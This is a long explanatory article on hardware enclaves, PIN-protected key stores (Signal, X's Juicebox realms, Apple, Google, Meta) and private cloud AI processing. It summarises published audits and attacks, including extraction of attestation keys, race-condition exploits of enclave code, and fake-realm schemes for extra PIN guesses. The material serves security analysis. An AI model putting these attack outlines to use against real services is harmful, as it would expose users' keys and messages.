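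Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by a team that included several of the WireTap researchers, extended the method to the newer DDR5. It extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and secret keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and showed that the stolen Intel keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

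All of these attacks required someone to open up a server and control its software. A remote hacker couldn't do this to the machines Signal rents, but a technician at the cloud company might be able to. Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent, so customers can't count on a patch.

But an attacker might not need to touch Signal's own machines. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to make a fake enclave look genuine. They would still need enough control over Signal's systems to connect the fake to an existing group or to phones. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but Signal already has that control, and SVR is supposed to protect customers from Signal too. The phones could reject the fake if they also checked that the machine was in a particular data centre. Connell and colleagues mention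 checks on the code, the platform version and the group's settings, but none on location.

Signal expected some physical attacks and designed its protocol to account for a device on the memory connection that rewinds up to two machines to an earlier state. But Connell and colleagues state that they cannot protect a single group against attacks that extract secrets from its enclaves, so they rely on the other two groups for that protection.

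The 2025 attacks somewhat weaken that argument. Intel's and AMD's enclaves run different code, so a software flaw in one would probably not affect the other. But both encrypt memory in a similar way, and similar devices worked against both. An attacker with physical access might therefore get two of the three secret numbers with the same basic method. The researchers did not demonstrate an attack on Amazon's Nitro, and under SVR3 one intact group is enough to enforce the limit on guesses. Under SVR2, breaking SGX alone would expose every PIN to offline guessing.

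### The flaws in contact discovery

An attacker can also get into an enclave through bugs in the operator's own code. In 2026 the security firm V12 found two critical flaws in enclave code that Signal had written. CyberInsider reported that both were in the contact discovery service, which is separate from SVR. V12's exploits did not recover anyone's PIN, backup key or messages.

Contact discovery tells users which people in their address book use Signal. The phone sends the numbers in the address book to an SGX enclave, which compares them with the list of Signal's users, so Signal never sees the address book. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory or imitate the enclave could learn whom a person knows.

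Both flaws were race conditions, in which a program goes wrong if two things happen in an unexpected order. The host computer decides when an enclave's tasks run, so a hostile operator can try to force the order that triggers the error. One flaw let V12 read any part of the enclave's memory. The other, more serious flaw let V12 run its own code inside the enclave.

The researchers tested their exploits on Intel hardware that matched the machines Signal rents from Microsoft, and each exploit extracted the private key that the enclave uses to set up encrypted connections with phones. Anyone with this key could pose as the enclave and decrypt the phone numbers that users sent. An attacker first had to control the server that housed the enclave, so ordinary hackers could not have used the flaws directly. But the enclave was meant to protect users from anyone who controlled the server, including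 Signal's own staff.

The enclave had correctly proved which code it was running, but that code was faulty, and attestation can't reveal a mistake in the published source. Unlike the critical flaws in Google's chips, which auditors found before launch, these were in a service people were already using.

Signal fixed both by changing the enclave code so that it no longer depended on the outside computer to get the timing right. CyberInsider wrote that Signal made the repairs on its servers and that users did not have to do anything. If contact discovery checks fingerprints as SVR does, Signal must also have updated the app to recognise the corrected enclave, perhaps in a routine release.

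Signal could run the corrected code on the same kind of rented machines, but Apple, without its administrator cards, would have needed a new fleet of HSMs to repair its vault. Signal's fix was also easier because contact discovery handles lookups and doesn't have to keep a customer's only copy of a secret.

A similar flaw in SVR would take longer to deal with. Signal could start a corrected group just as quickly, but the existing records would stay in the faulty enclaves until users' phones created new ones, which could take 90 days. Users who had lost their phones would need the old group to recover their secrets. Signal would have to decide whether to keep it running for them or shut it down to protect everyone else. Signal has said it would rather discard secrets than leak them, which suggests it would shut the group down.

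## Juicebox and the dispute over X's encrypted chat

Signal splits each user's secret among three kinds of enclave, but it runs all of them itself. Juicebox, an open-source protocol, lets a different organisation run each server, so none of them can open a record alone. *Juicebox Protocol* (Trapp and Ongaro, 2025) presents it as a way to store a secret in several places and recover it with a simple PIN.

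X, formerly Twitter, used Juicebox for the encrypted chat it launched in June 2025. X runs every server, so splitting the secret among them does not by itself keep X out. Users depend on the HSMs that X says some of the servers use, and X had published nothing about those HSMs at launch.

### How two servers out of three release a secret

Juicebox calls each server a realm. A realm can run on an ordinary computer or inside HSMs. Whoever sets up the system decides how many realms there are and how many a recovery needs.

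Suppose there are three realms and any two are enough. Each user has a secret number $s$, which no single realm should know. A standard way to split it is to pick a random number $d$ and give the realms the shares $s+d$, $s+2d$ and $s+3d$. If $s$ is 7 and $d$ is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. Anyone with the first two can double 12 and subtract 17 to get 7. Anyone with the last two can triple 17 and subtract twice 22, which also gives 7. The first realm learns nothing from its 12, which could be 7 + 5, 3 + 9 or any other sum. (Real systems do this with remainders of very large numbers.)

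The phone never needs to see these shares. It turns the PIN into a number $h$ and runs the blinded exchange from WhatsApp's protocol with two realms, neither of which learns the PIN. It gets $h^{s+d}$ from the first and $h^{s+2d}$ from the second, and combines them:

$$\frac{(h^{s+d})^2}{h^{s+2d}} = h^s$$

The phone now has to convince the realms that its user typed the right PIN. Matthew Green (2025), in *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, explains how:

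1. The phone uses the result to compute a different tag for each realm.
2. Each realm compares its tag with the copy it stored when the user enrolled.
3. If they match, the realm sets its count of attempts back to zero and releases its part of the user's stored secret, which is encrypted under a key that depends on the PIN.

The count rises with every attempt, and at the limit the realm locks or destroys the record.

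If one realm fails, users can still recover their secrets from the other two, whereas Signal's third version needs all three groups. But an attacker could get extra guesses by using different pairs of realms. Juicebox's HSM software tries to prevent this by having servers share their guess counts through a consensus protocol.

### When one company runs all three

If three separate organisations run the realms, a thief has to break into two of them, or a government has to compel two. But an operator that runs all three on ordinary servers can copy two shares and calculate $s$. It can then compute $h^s$ for every possible PIN on its own machines and check each result against a stored tag. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 values, so even key stretching would not delay the operator for long.

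Splitting the secret would still protect users from a hacker who got into only one of the servers. But it does little to protect them from the operator. Nora Trapp, who designed the protocol, has publicly warned companies not to put all the realms under one provider's control.

HSMs are the other way to keep the operator out. Juicebox's developers wrote software for HSMs made by Entrust, which also appears to have made Meta's. They also published a script for a key ceremony. According to Green, a group of administrators follows the script to certify that they set up the HSM correctly and destroyed every card that could reprogram it.

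The script seems practical enough for others to borrow from. CalyxOS (2026), which makes a version of Android, used some of the script's commands when it redesigned how it signs its software. The commands compute a hash of an entire disk, so participants can check that nobody has altered the disk before they start a computer from it. CalyxOS also bought the computer from a randomly chosen shop just before its ceremony, so that an attacker could not tamper with it in advance.

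The developers had little chance to use their own procedure. Trapp told Green in June 2025 that the project had shut down more than a year earlier and that nobody was actively maintaining the code. As far as Green knew, the HSM version had run in only one test deployment.

The same HSM code can also run on an ordinary computer, using a "software HSM" meant for testing. The software version follows the same protocol but has no physical protection, so an administrator could read its keys.

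### The dispute of June 2025

Elon Musk announced the new chat, then called XChat, on 1 June 2025. CyberInsider's *XChat's end-to-end encryption critically weak, warns researcher* (2025) reported that XChat would have end-to-end encryption and use Juicebox to protect each user's private key with a PIN.

In X's earlier encrypted messages, each device had its own private key, so a new phone could not read old conversations. Security researcher Matthew Garrett wrote in *Twitter's new encrypted DMs aren't better than the old ones* that X now stored one private key for each user in Juicebox, where the user's other devices could fetch it. Because XChat, the new system, had no forward secrecy, that key could decrypt all of the user's existing messages.

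Green agreed with Garrett that this key storage was the system's main weakness. To the best of his knowledge, X ran all the realms itself, in software. If so, X could probably get any user's key, whether for its own purposes or because a court demanded it.

On 10 June Green added a reply from an engineering lead at X, who said that some of the realms did use HSMs. X had not publicised this or published the key ceremonies, which Green found confusing because a company that had gone to such trouble would normally want people to know. The only evidence that the realms used HSMs was one or two posts by someone at X.

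Trapp examined the realms from outside and found four. Two were ordinary software, because they lacked the extra layer of encryption that Juicebox uses to protect messages on their way into an HSM. The other two appeared to be running Juicebox's HSM code, but this didn't prove that they had real HSMs. X's servers reported how long they took to process each request, and Trapp thought they were too fast for real HSMs, which are usually much slower. She concluded that X was probably using the software HSM.

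Green acknowledged that X might still be using HSMs. Some HSMs are faster than others, and the engineer may have been right. But X's users had no way to tell. A real HSM whose cards X had destroyed would send a phone the same replies as the test program on an ordinary server, and both would refuse further guesses once someone reached the limit. They would differ only if X tried to get around the limit, which a user would not see. Green therefore advised people without a very strong password to assume that X's administrators could recover their keys until X proved that it used HSMs and had destroyed the cards.

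He later told TechCrunch, for its article *X is now offering me end-to-end encrypted chat*, that he would trust XChat no more than X's unencrypted messages until someone reputable had fully audited it. Garrett told TechCrunch that if X had been untrustworthy or incompetent when it first set up the system, nobody could show that the system was secure at all. X did not respond to several of TechCrunch's questions.

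### What X has published since

X has since answered several of these questions. According to its help page *About Chat*, the service now has three realms, all run by X, and two of them use HSMs. The page links to what X says are details of the key ceremony for these HSMs, and to the HSM software, which is Juicebox's open-source code.

X's *Cryptography primer*, a guide for developers, concedes that isolating the realms from one another "would not mean much" when X runs them all. X relies on the HSMs instead. A recovery needs two of the three realms, so at least one of the two has to be an HSM realm. Two of the four realms that Trapp found were ordinary software, so if any two were enough at the time, X could have recovered keys without an HSM.

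Neither page says when the ceremony took place or what happened to records users made before it. If X once stored enough shares on ordinary servers and somebody kept a copy, new HSMs would not make that copy harmless. The help page says X is still working on a way to replace users' private keys, so someone with an old copy might still be able to read current messages.

X also says that it cannot guess a user's PIN, even if someone controls all the realms, which is slightly too strong even if the HSMs work perfectly. Chat PINs have four digits, and each realm allows 20 wrong attempts. X can read the share in its software realm, so it needs only one HSM realm for each guess. X could make 20 guesses, or 40 if the two HSM realms count wrong attempts separately, as the developer guide implies. Forty guesses have a 1 in 250 chance of finding a random PIN, and the PINs people choose are easier to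 guess.

A successful recovery resets the guess count, as in WhatsApp's vault, so an attacker could gain more guesses over time. Green thought this would usually be slow, but faster if a web browser remembered the PIN and logged in automatically. He suggested that the servers tell users how many wrong guesses there had been since their last login.

The limit also depends on what X did with the administrator cards. The help page and the developer guide do not specify whether X destroyed them. Juicebox's script requires their destruction, but X could have changed the script, so the answer would have to come from X's own ceremony document. A useful record would list who attended, which program they loaded, what they did with every card, and which public keys the HSMs generated. Outsiders could then compare those keys with the ones that phones use today. Without that comparison, they could not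 tell whether X had held a flawless ceremony for one set of HSMs and connected its users to another.

The comparison matters because X also tells phones which realms to use. According to the primer, phones receive this information from X's servers along with the user's public-key record. If X sent a new user the addresses and keys of fake realms, the phone would store its secret there, and X could guess the PIN offline. Messenger requires Cloudflare to sign the public keys of Meta's HSMs, and Signal's app checks the enclave's code. X's two pages don't describe a similar check.

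False realms could also threaten existing records. Green worked out an attack in which a false realm uses the same identifying number as a real one. The phone would compute the same tag for both, so an attacker running the false realm could learn the tag that resets the real realm's count, then keep resetting it and guess without limit. Green was almost certain that the attack would fail in practice, and Trapp pointed out several obstacles. Green described it mainly to show how easily a protocol of this kind can depend on an unchecked assumption, in this case that no two realms share a number.

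X has also had an outside audit. The security firm Trail of Bits spent four weeks reviewing the chat system in October 2025. Trail of Bits' *X XChat* (2025) lists six problems, three of them high-severity:

- The software did not validate encrypted conversation keys.
- It did not reject long-term identity keys that lacked a signature.
- It did not check whether the server had sent an old conversation key again.

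These findings concern how the software handles keys when people exchange messages. Flaws there could put a conversation at risk even if the key store were perfect. In its developer guide, X now tells apps to verify the signature on another user's public keys and to stop if it is wrong. None of the six findings' titles mentions the realms, the HSMs or the ceremony. The audit partly meets Green's demand for a reputable review, but the list of findings does not show that anyone outside X has inspected the HSMs.

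X plans to let users choose realms run by other organisations, which is how Trapp wanted companies to use Juicebox. How much this would help depends on which realms X gave up. If another organisation took over only the software realm, X would still run both HSM realms, which are enough for a recovery. X would then have to use an HSM for both halves of every guess, cutting its guesses from 40 to 20, but users would still depend entirely on X's HSMs and on what happened to the HSMs' cards. If X ran only one of the three realms, it could not recover anyone's key without another organisation's help, even if it had kept every card.

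## What the key stores have in common and where they differ

The five key stores differ in what the operator can still change and in how much of this outsiders have checked. If a key store loses its keys, customers who still have a working phone can usually make a new record, so the table's last column is about people who have lost their phones.

| Key store | What happens when someone changes the guarding code | Who can send phones to a new key store | Who has checked the design | What people without a phone lose if it fails |
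|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple says it destroyed the cards that allow changes, and the HSMs delete their private key if anyone tampers with them | Apple, with a software update | No published audit of the HSMs; Katalov studied the parts a phone can reach | Passwords, passkeys and the keys to other end-to-end encrypted data |
| Google | The chips erase their keys first | Google, by signing a new list of public keys | Hemmel and colleagues, for NCC Group, in 2018 | Backed-up app data and apparently passkeys |
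| Meta | Nobody can update the HSMs in service, if staff wiped the cards as planned | For WhatsApp, Meta with an app update; for Messenger, Meta and Cloudflare together | Doussot and colleagues, for NCC Group, in 2021; Davies, Hesse and colleagues analysed the protocol | Chat history |
| Signal | The new code can't read the old records | Signal, with an app update that accepts the new code | NCC Group audited SVR2, and anyone can read the source code | Contacts, and probably message backups, which need a token from the enclaves |
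| X | Unclear, because X's guides do not say whether it destroyed the cards | X, from its servers | Trail of Bits reviewed the chat software, but apparently not the HSMs | Existing encrypted messages |

Apart from X, whose position is unclear, the operators have all given up much the same power, the ability to open existing records by changing the code. None of them has promised to run the same code forever, and each can build a new key store with any rules it likes. But an operator that wants the records in the old store, or is ordered to get them, needs some method other than new code.

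### The routes that remain

The operator's software on the phone handles the PIN before the key store does, so an update to that software could record the PIN. Doussot and colleagues listed this among the ways a tampered WhatsApp app could expose backups, and assumed that WhatsApp had controls to prevent it. Google keeps the PIN away from much of its own code. Walfish explains that Android itself handles the PIN, and that Google Play services receives it only when a customer recovers a backup and types the old phone's PIN on a screen that Google Play services provides. Google Play services then discards the PIN, but an altered version could keep it.

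An operator with a captured PIN can open existing records by presenting the PIN to the key store. The store releases the key on the first try, so the guess limit never applies. Google's 2018 promise that nobody could read a backup without the passcode would still be true, because the operator would have the passcode.

An update that captures PINs is a risk only to people who type their PIN after installing it. Apple and Google mostly use the phone's screen lock, which people type all the time, whereas WhatsApp users may rarely need their backup password. An operator that can alter a working phone may not need the PIN, because the phone already has the data in readable form. The key store matters most to people whose phones are lost or broken, and no update can capture their PIN until they start a recovery.

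A new fleet with different code can access only the records that phones make after switching to it. Hemmel and colleagues made the same assumption in their threat model, where an honest fleet protects the customer's record before the attack begins. But switching is routine. If one of Google's chips goes offline unexpectedly, staff can retire its fleet by sending new public keys to every Android phone, and a hostile switch would look much the same from outside.

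A new record can also contain an old secret. Phones running Signal copy the same secret into the new enclaves, and WhatsApp's backup key usually stays the same, so whoever controlled the bad fleet might be able to open backups made long before the switch.

Redirection can affect even existing records if phones don't check which HSM they are connected to. Garrett pointed out in *Twitter's new encrypted DMs aren't better than the old ones* that an untrustworthy operator could then capture the encrypted private key when a genuine HSM released it at login, and would need only the user's PIN to decrypt it.

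A faked ceremony is worse because it exposes every record the fleet ever receives. If somebody copied the administrator cards or loaded a program with a backdoor, the operator could open the records of people who lost their phones years ago, without sending anyone an update. Doussot and colleagues warn that it may be possible to read a smartcard through a plastic tamper-evident bag. Apple's staff attested that the bags holding their cards had stayed sealed, but that does not by itself rule out a copy.

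A government can't make Apple use cards that no longer exist. It could order the company to set up a new fleet, keep the cards this time and release an update that moves phones to the new fleet. This would expose only the records that phones create there.

### Defences against these routes

Google's engineers faced a similar problem on the phone itself, where a security chip checks the PIN and accepts only signed firmware. In *Insider Attack Resistance*, a post on Google's blog for Android developers, Shawn Willden (2018) pointed out that the signing keys must exist somewhere and somebody must have access to them. Locking the keys away more carefully still leaves those people open to coercion or trickery. He thought this endangered the employees themselves as well as customers' data.

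Google designed the chip in its Pixel 2 phone to accept new firmware only after the owner's passcode is entered. Staff can force an update without it, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets that decrypt the owner's data. An order to remove the chip's guess limit, like the one in the San Bernardino case, would fail on such a phone because loading the new firmware would require the passcode that the FBI was trying to find.

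*Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem*, René Mayrhofer's 2019 talk at the Enigma security conference, described how the next model, the Pixel 3, did this. The phone puts new firmware in an inactive slot and does not trust it until the owner enters the right PIN. According to the talk's abstract, even Google and the phone's manufacturer are "technically incapable" of sending out firmware that extracts a customer's keys without the customer's cooperation. Android's rules for manufacturers already strongly recommended this kind of protection and warned that it would probably become compulsory.

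This works well for a lost or seized phone, because the owner isn't there to type the PIN. It is weaker for a phone in daily use, because the owner can't tell good firmware from bad and may approve bad firmware just by entering the PIN as usual.

It also doesn't stop an operating system from capturing the PIN. Mayrhofer's answer was to make changes to the operating system visible. When the phone starts, it records a fingerprint of its operating system, which its secure hardware can sign for a remote checker. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of the version Google has published and compare the two, so a special version made for one customer would show a different fingerprint. On one of his slides, Mayrhofer called auditability "a key defense against insider attacks". But only some phones offered this check in 2019, and somebody had to carry it out. The fingerprint also doesn't cover apps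 that update separately, such as Google Play services, which takes the old PIN during a recovery.

WhatsApp has a comparable check for people who use it in a browser. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe a browser extension from 2022 that compares a hash of the running code with one that Cloudflare holds. WhatsApp could still send bad code to everyone, but would struggle to send it to one person unnoticed. The extension doesn't check the phone app, which is where people set up encrypted backups.

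Cloudflare also audits the directory of public keys that WhatsApp's users need to message each other. WhatsApp arranges the keys in a hash tree and issues a new numbered version at regular intervals. Cloudflare checks that no two versions share a number and that each one correctly builds on the last, without seeing anyone's phone number. The proofs are public, so anyone can repeat the check. Cloudflare took on a similar job for Signal in August 2026, according to Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026).

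These logs cover people's messaging keys, not the keys of HSM fleets. Extending them to fleets should be fairly easy, because an operator has few fleets and seldom replaces them. A public log would make it hard to secretly redirect one customer to a different fleet. But it would not expose a bad fleet that everybody uses, and neither does Cloudflare's signature on the keys of Messenger's fleets.

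Somebody outside the company therefore has to inspect the fleet and its ceremony. Doussot and colleagues cite the companies that issue certificates for secure websites. Microsoft requires yearly independent audits before its software will trust such a company, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a similar rule. An issuer that refuses an audit risks losing its business. Nobody can put this kind of pressure on the operators of the key stores, so Apple and Google would have to impose the audits on themselves.

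Regular publication could also help against a government order. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) commits the company to publishing evidence for each new fleet. If Meta did this several times and then stopped, people would notice. A government that wanted Meta to keep its cards would have to accept that people would notice or make Meta fake the evidence. Faking it would be much harder if independent witnesses attended the ceremony.

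### Binding against repair

An operator that can repair a key store's code can also sabotage it, because the hardware can verify who signed an update but not its purpose. An operator that gives up the ability to sabotage the code therefore can't repair it either, and any flaw remains until the operator replaces the hardware fleet.

This affects minor flaws as well as serious ones. Hemmel and colleagues reported 13 problems in the firmware of Google's chips. By the time of their public report, Google had fixed four, including both critical ones, but six were still listed only as "reported". In one of the six, the firmware did not consistently wipe sensitive data from part of its memory. Engineers could fix this on an ordinary server in the next update, but any update to these chips erases the keys, so Google has good reason to save minor repairs for the next fleet.

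Replacing the fleet wouldn't stop someone who had extracted a private key before the operator erased it and had also copied the escrow records. They could keep guessing PINs against the copies. Customers would have to replace the secrets inside the records, and even that would protect only new data.

Phones can avoid some of this trade-off. Updating the program that guards the secrets on a Pixel 2 wipes them, but according to Mayrhofer's slides, engineers can install a new program beside the old one, and each secret moves across when the owner next uses it. On a Pixel 3, the owner's PIN lets the chip keep its secrets through an update. In both cases the company can make repairs, but only with the owner's help.

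A hardware security module (HSM) serves millions of people, so one customer's PIN can't authorise an update for everyone. To fix a flaw, the operator has to start a new fleet of HSMs instead. The longer it keeps the old fleet running for people who have lost their phones, the more time an attacker has to exploit the flaw.

Locking out the operator still seems reasonable for a key store, because the code is small enough for experts to examine closely beforehand and most customers can replace a lost record. Locking out the operator would be much harder to justify for software that needs frequent changes.

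### When a lockout works

The five cases suggest five conditions for a lockout to work.

The secret has to be small, and people should rarely need it. WhatsApp's backup key is 32 bytes long however large the backup is, so an HSM can guard the key while the encrypted backup sits on an ordinary server. Most users need the key only when they change phones, which leaves few chances to intercept it. Green explains in *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* that X stores private keys this way to support web browsers, which may keep nothing between visits. People who use X in a browser may therefore have to fetch their key often, which would give an attacker more chances to intercept it.

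The rule a key store enforces has to be short and final. A limit on guesses needs no interpretation or later revision, whereas Tait's vault for the police would have needed people to judge each request. Even a limit on guesses is hard to program correctly, as the critical flaws in Google's firmware showed.

This kind of lockout only works if the operator can tolerate losing the secret. Apple can let its HSMs delete their private key because most customers still have the original data on a device. An operator whose HSMs held the only copy of something valuable would be tempted to keep a spare key, which would undo the lockout.

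Outsiders have to be able to check the lockout, because otherwise customers can't distinguish it from an empty promise. A lockout that nobody can check may still defeat a court order, since the company can't comply. Signal comes closest to letting outsiders check its lockout, as long as its users trust the makers of the processors. Apple, Google and Meta don't let outsiders check every step from the source code to the machines in use today.

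The operator must also have no other way to get what the key store protects. Apple's vault can't keep Apple from reading a customer's messages if an ordinary iCloud backup contains the key to them. Meta comes closer to meeting this condition with WhatsApp, because Apple or Google stores the backups. But all five companies write the software that takes the customer's PIN, so none of them fully meets it. If the ceremony was conducted honestly and the hardware is secure, an existing record is safe from its operator until the customer types the PIN into altered software. The operator would have to put that software on the customer's phone, where someone else might find it.

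## Cloud AI services that keep operators from reading requests

A key store only has to check a PIN and release a key, so the backup can stay encrypted. But a model in a cloud AI service can't summarise a message without reading it, so the message has to exist in readable form somewhere in the operator's data centre. Techniques for computing on encrypted data can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, as Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), NCC Group's review of Google's service.

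Apple, Google and Meta have built servers that process readable requests but keep company staff from seeing them. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024. Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute followed in 2025. All three protect what people send to an AI model with remote attestation, which Signal also uses to protect PINs.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

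Apple's devices run small models themselves and send harder tasks to PCC. Its original servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on those of the iPhone and Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request works roughly like this:

1. The phone asks for some nodes. A load balancer, which spreads work among the servers, suggests a few that are probably free.
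2. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, and rejects any node whose software is not in Apple's public log.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining nodes can read it.
4. The request passes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. One node decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer.
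6. The node deletes the user's data.

Apple also added safeguards in case deletion fails. The node regularly recycles the memory that handles requests. It encrypts its data disk with a random key, which it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable after a restart.

The log in step 2 is a transparency log, a public record that an operator can add to but can't secretly edit. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree, like the ones that protect the failure counters in Google's vault. Anyone with the tree's top value can check that an entry is present by recomputing the hashes on the path from the entry to the top, which takes about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

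Apple's log contains a fingerprint of every version of the software that nodes run. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. Phones may therefore send requests to a new version for up to three months before outsiders can examine it.

Outsiders mostly get Apple's Private Cloud Compute software as machine code, because Apple publishes the source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Signal's enclaves are easier to check because their source code is public. Apple does give researchers tools for running its server software on a Mac, and *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code of the attacker's choice.

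### No way in for administrators

An engineer who logs in to a live server on an ordinary cloud service to fix a fault can usually see whatever the server is handling. PCC nodes have no remote login and no debugging tools. They also have no general-purpose logging system, because an engineer might accidentally use one to record people's requests. Staff get a fixed set of measurements and log messages that Apple has reviewed in advance.

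An administrator can't install the missing tools either. Each node runs only the programs on a list that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. To change the list, Apple has to release new software, and phones will reject that software unless it is in the log.

Someone could still tamper with the hardware, so Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and switching on a tamper sensor. Several teams inspect the server again at the data centre, watched by an observer from outside Apple, before it gets the certificate that phones check for.

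### Stopping Apple from choosing a user's server

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few nodes anyway. Its defence, which it calls target diffusion, is to make it hard to send a particular person's requests to those nodes. The relay hides the phone's address, and the load balancer receives only the information it needs to find the right model.

Apple still has to know that a request comes from a genuine customer. It uses a blind signature, which lets a server approve a token without seeing it. The server has a public number $e$ and a secret number $d$, chosen so that raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original number. (The arithmetic again uses remainders.) The phone turns a random token into a number $m$, picks a random number $r$ and sends $mr^e$. The server signs it by computing

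$$(mr^e)^d = m^d r$$

The phone divides by $r$, which leaves $m^d$, a valid signature on $m$. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can check the signature but can't tell which customer received it.

The load balancer therefore chooses nodes without knowing who sent the request. If, for example, an attacker controls one node in 1,000 and each phone encrypts its request to ten nodes picked at random, the attacker could read up to 1% of requests but couldn't choose whose. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could send more traffic to the compromised nodes, but Apple says that statistical checks on the load balancer's choices can detect this.

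### Google's gatekeeper

Google announced that Private AI Compute would improve the suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summarise recordings in more languages. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the servers that pass requests to and from it run in enclaves. Two internet infrastructure companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, run the relays that hide users' IP addresses.

A phone using PCC checks the server's software itself, but a Google phone relies on Google to do this. The Google phone encrypts its request with a long-lived public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore will decrypt for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

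Anderson and colleagues conclude that this strongly protects against a rogue employee, but that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to "as a whole organization", for example by having Borg Prime give a token to an altered server. They consider this power unavoidable, since Google makes the TPUs and could build a leak into them.

A chip could be secretly redesigned, but that would be much slower and more expensive than issuing a false token, so users would still benefit if their phones could check the software for themselves. Google already publishes fingerprints of the programs its servers run, and in November 2025 it said that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestations.

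NCC Group's consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, mostly between April and September 2025. They examined the overall architecture and several components in detail, including the encryption, the relay system and the log. They did not examine the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps. The report lists three medium-risk findings, four low-risk and four informational. All 11 had the status "Reported" when the report came out, although Google said it was working on them.

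Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker crash the service by using up its memory. The third could reveal who sent a request. A phone identifies itself to Google to get a blind-signed token, then uses the token anonymously. If only one person were using the service at that moment, Google could match the two steps by their timing. Google replied that matching the steps would be difficult because so many people use the service at once. The auditors agreed, but still considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider might carry out the attack unnoticed.

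The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that the TPU platform has no remote login. Google's staff have wider access for repairs, but Google says they can use it only on a freshly installed server, before the AI service is loaded. This resembles the rule that the Cloud Key Vault's chips must be wiped before an update. The auditors thought the access rules were reasonable but did not test whether the servers enforced them.

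The auditors also had to rely on Google for some of the evidence. To show that a crash would not save users' data to a file, Google's staff crashed three programs while the auditors watched over a shared screen. At the time of the auditors' report, only Google and auditors it had let into its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised the service.

### Meta's two audits

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users request summaries of their unread messages or help with writing, as heise online's *Writing Help* reported. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken the protection make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". The service runs on AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips, with Fastly as the relay. As with PCC, the phone checks the attestation itself. It also requires Cloudflare's signature on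 the fingerprint of the first server it contacts. That server then checks the servers that run the models.

Meta published two outside audits. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, 2025). Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. NCC Group found another 21 (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, 2025). Meta fixed 16 of those, accepted the risk of four and had not yet fixed one.

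Several of the flaws would have let someone cheat the attestation, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The server loaded some of its settings after taking the fingerprint of its software, so a Meta insider could have added a setting that loaded malicious code, and the fingerprint would still have matched. The attestation also contained nothing specific to the phone's connection, so someone who broke into an enclave once and stole its keys could have reused its old attestation to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta now restricts the settings and includes a random number from the phone in each attestation.

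A transparency log can cause a similar problem, because old versions stay in it after someone finds flaws in them. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could have kept using any old version with known flaws. Meta now makes approvals expire, and those for the servers' software last three weeks.

Meta only partly fixed two of the high-severity problems. The first is that an attestation proves that the processor is a genuine AMD chip but not where it is, so the chip could be in an attacker's workshop. Signal's enclaves face the same danger. Meta now lists its chips in a public log, but outsiders can't tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with the chips. The second is that outsiders can't rebuild the servers' software from source code and get the same fingerprint. In April 2026 Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress on this but that it was still difficult.

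The two audits disagree about the log. Hess and colleagues describe it as a public, append-only ledger. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Cloudflare signed and published the fingerprints but did not appear to keep them in a hash tree. If they are right, Cloudflare could sign a bad version for Meta and leave it off the public log, and the log's structure would not reveal the omission. Meta acknowledges that the two companies could defeat the system by working together, and says later versions will not rely on trusting any one outside company.

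### Apple's software in Google's data centres

PCC used only Apple hardware until June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the most demanding tasks would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions Apple has approved. But Google now has physical control of some of the machines, and researchers had extracted attestation keys from Intel servers in 2025.

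Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers' hardware for any component that could leak users' data, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough by itself to defeat the check. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. It said the Google version would get its full protections only gradually, during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide later in 2026.

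### What the operator gives up

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) avoids the key stores' conflict between binding the operator and allowing repairs. A PCC node stores nothing that customers could lose, so Apple can fix a bug by releasing new software and restarting the node.

The same freedom lets Apple release harmful software. A court could order it to write a version that copies people's requests, sign that version and add it to the log. Phones would accept it because they can check that a version is in the log but not what it does. Researchers might find the copying code once Apple published the software, but by then it could have been running for weeks. Only requests made before the new version ran would be safe, because the nodes would already have deleted them. Apple also writes the phone's software, so it could copy a request before the phone encrypts it, just as the operator of a key store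 could capture a PIN.

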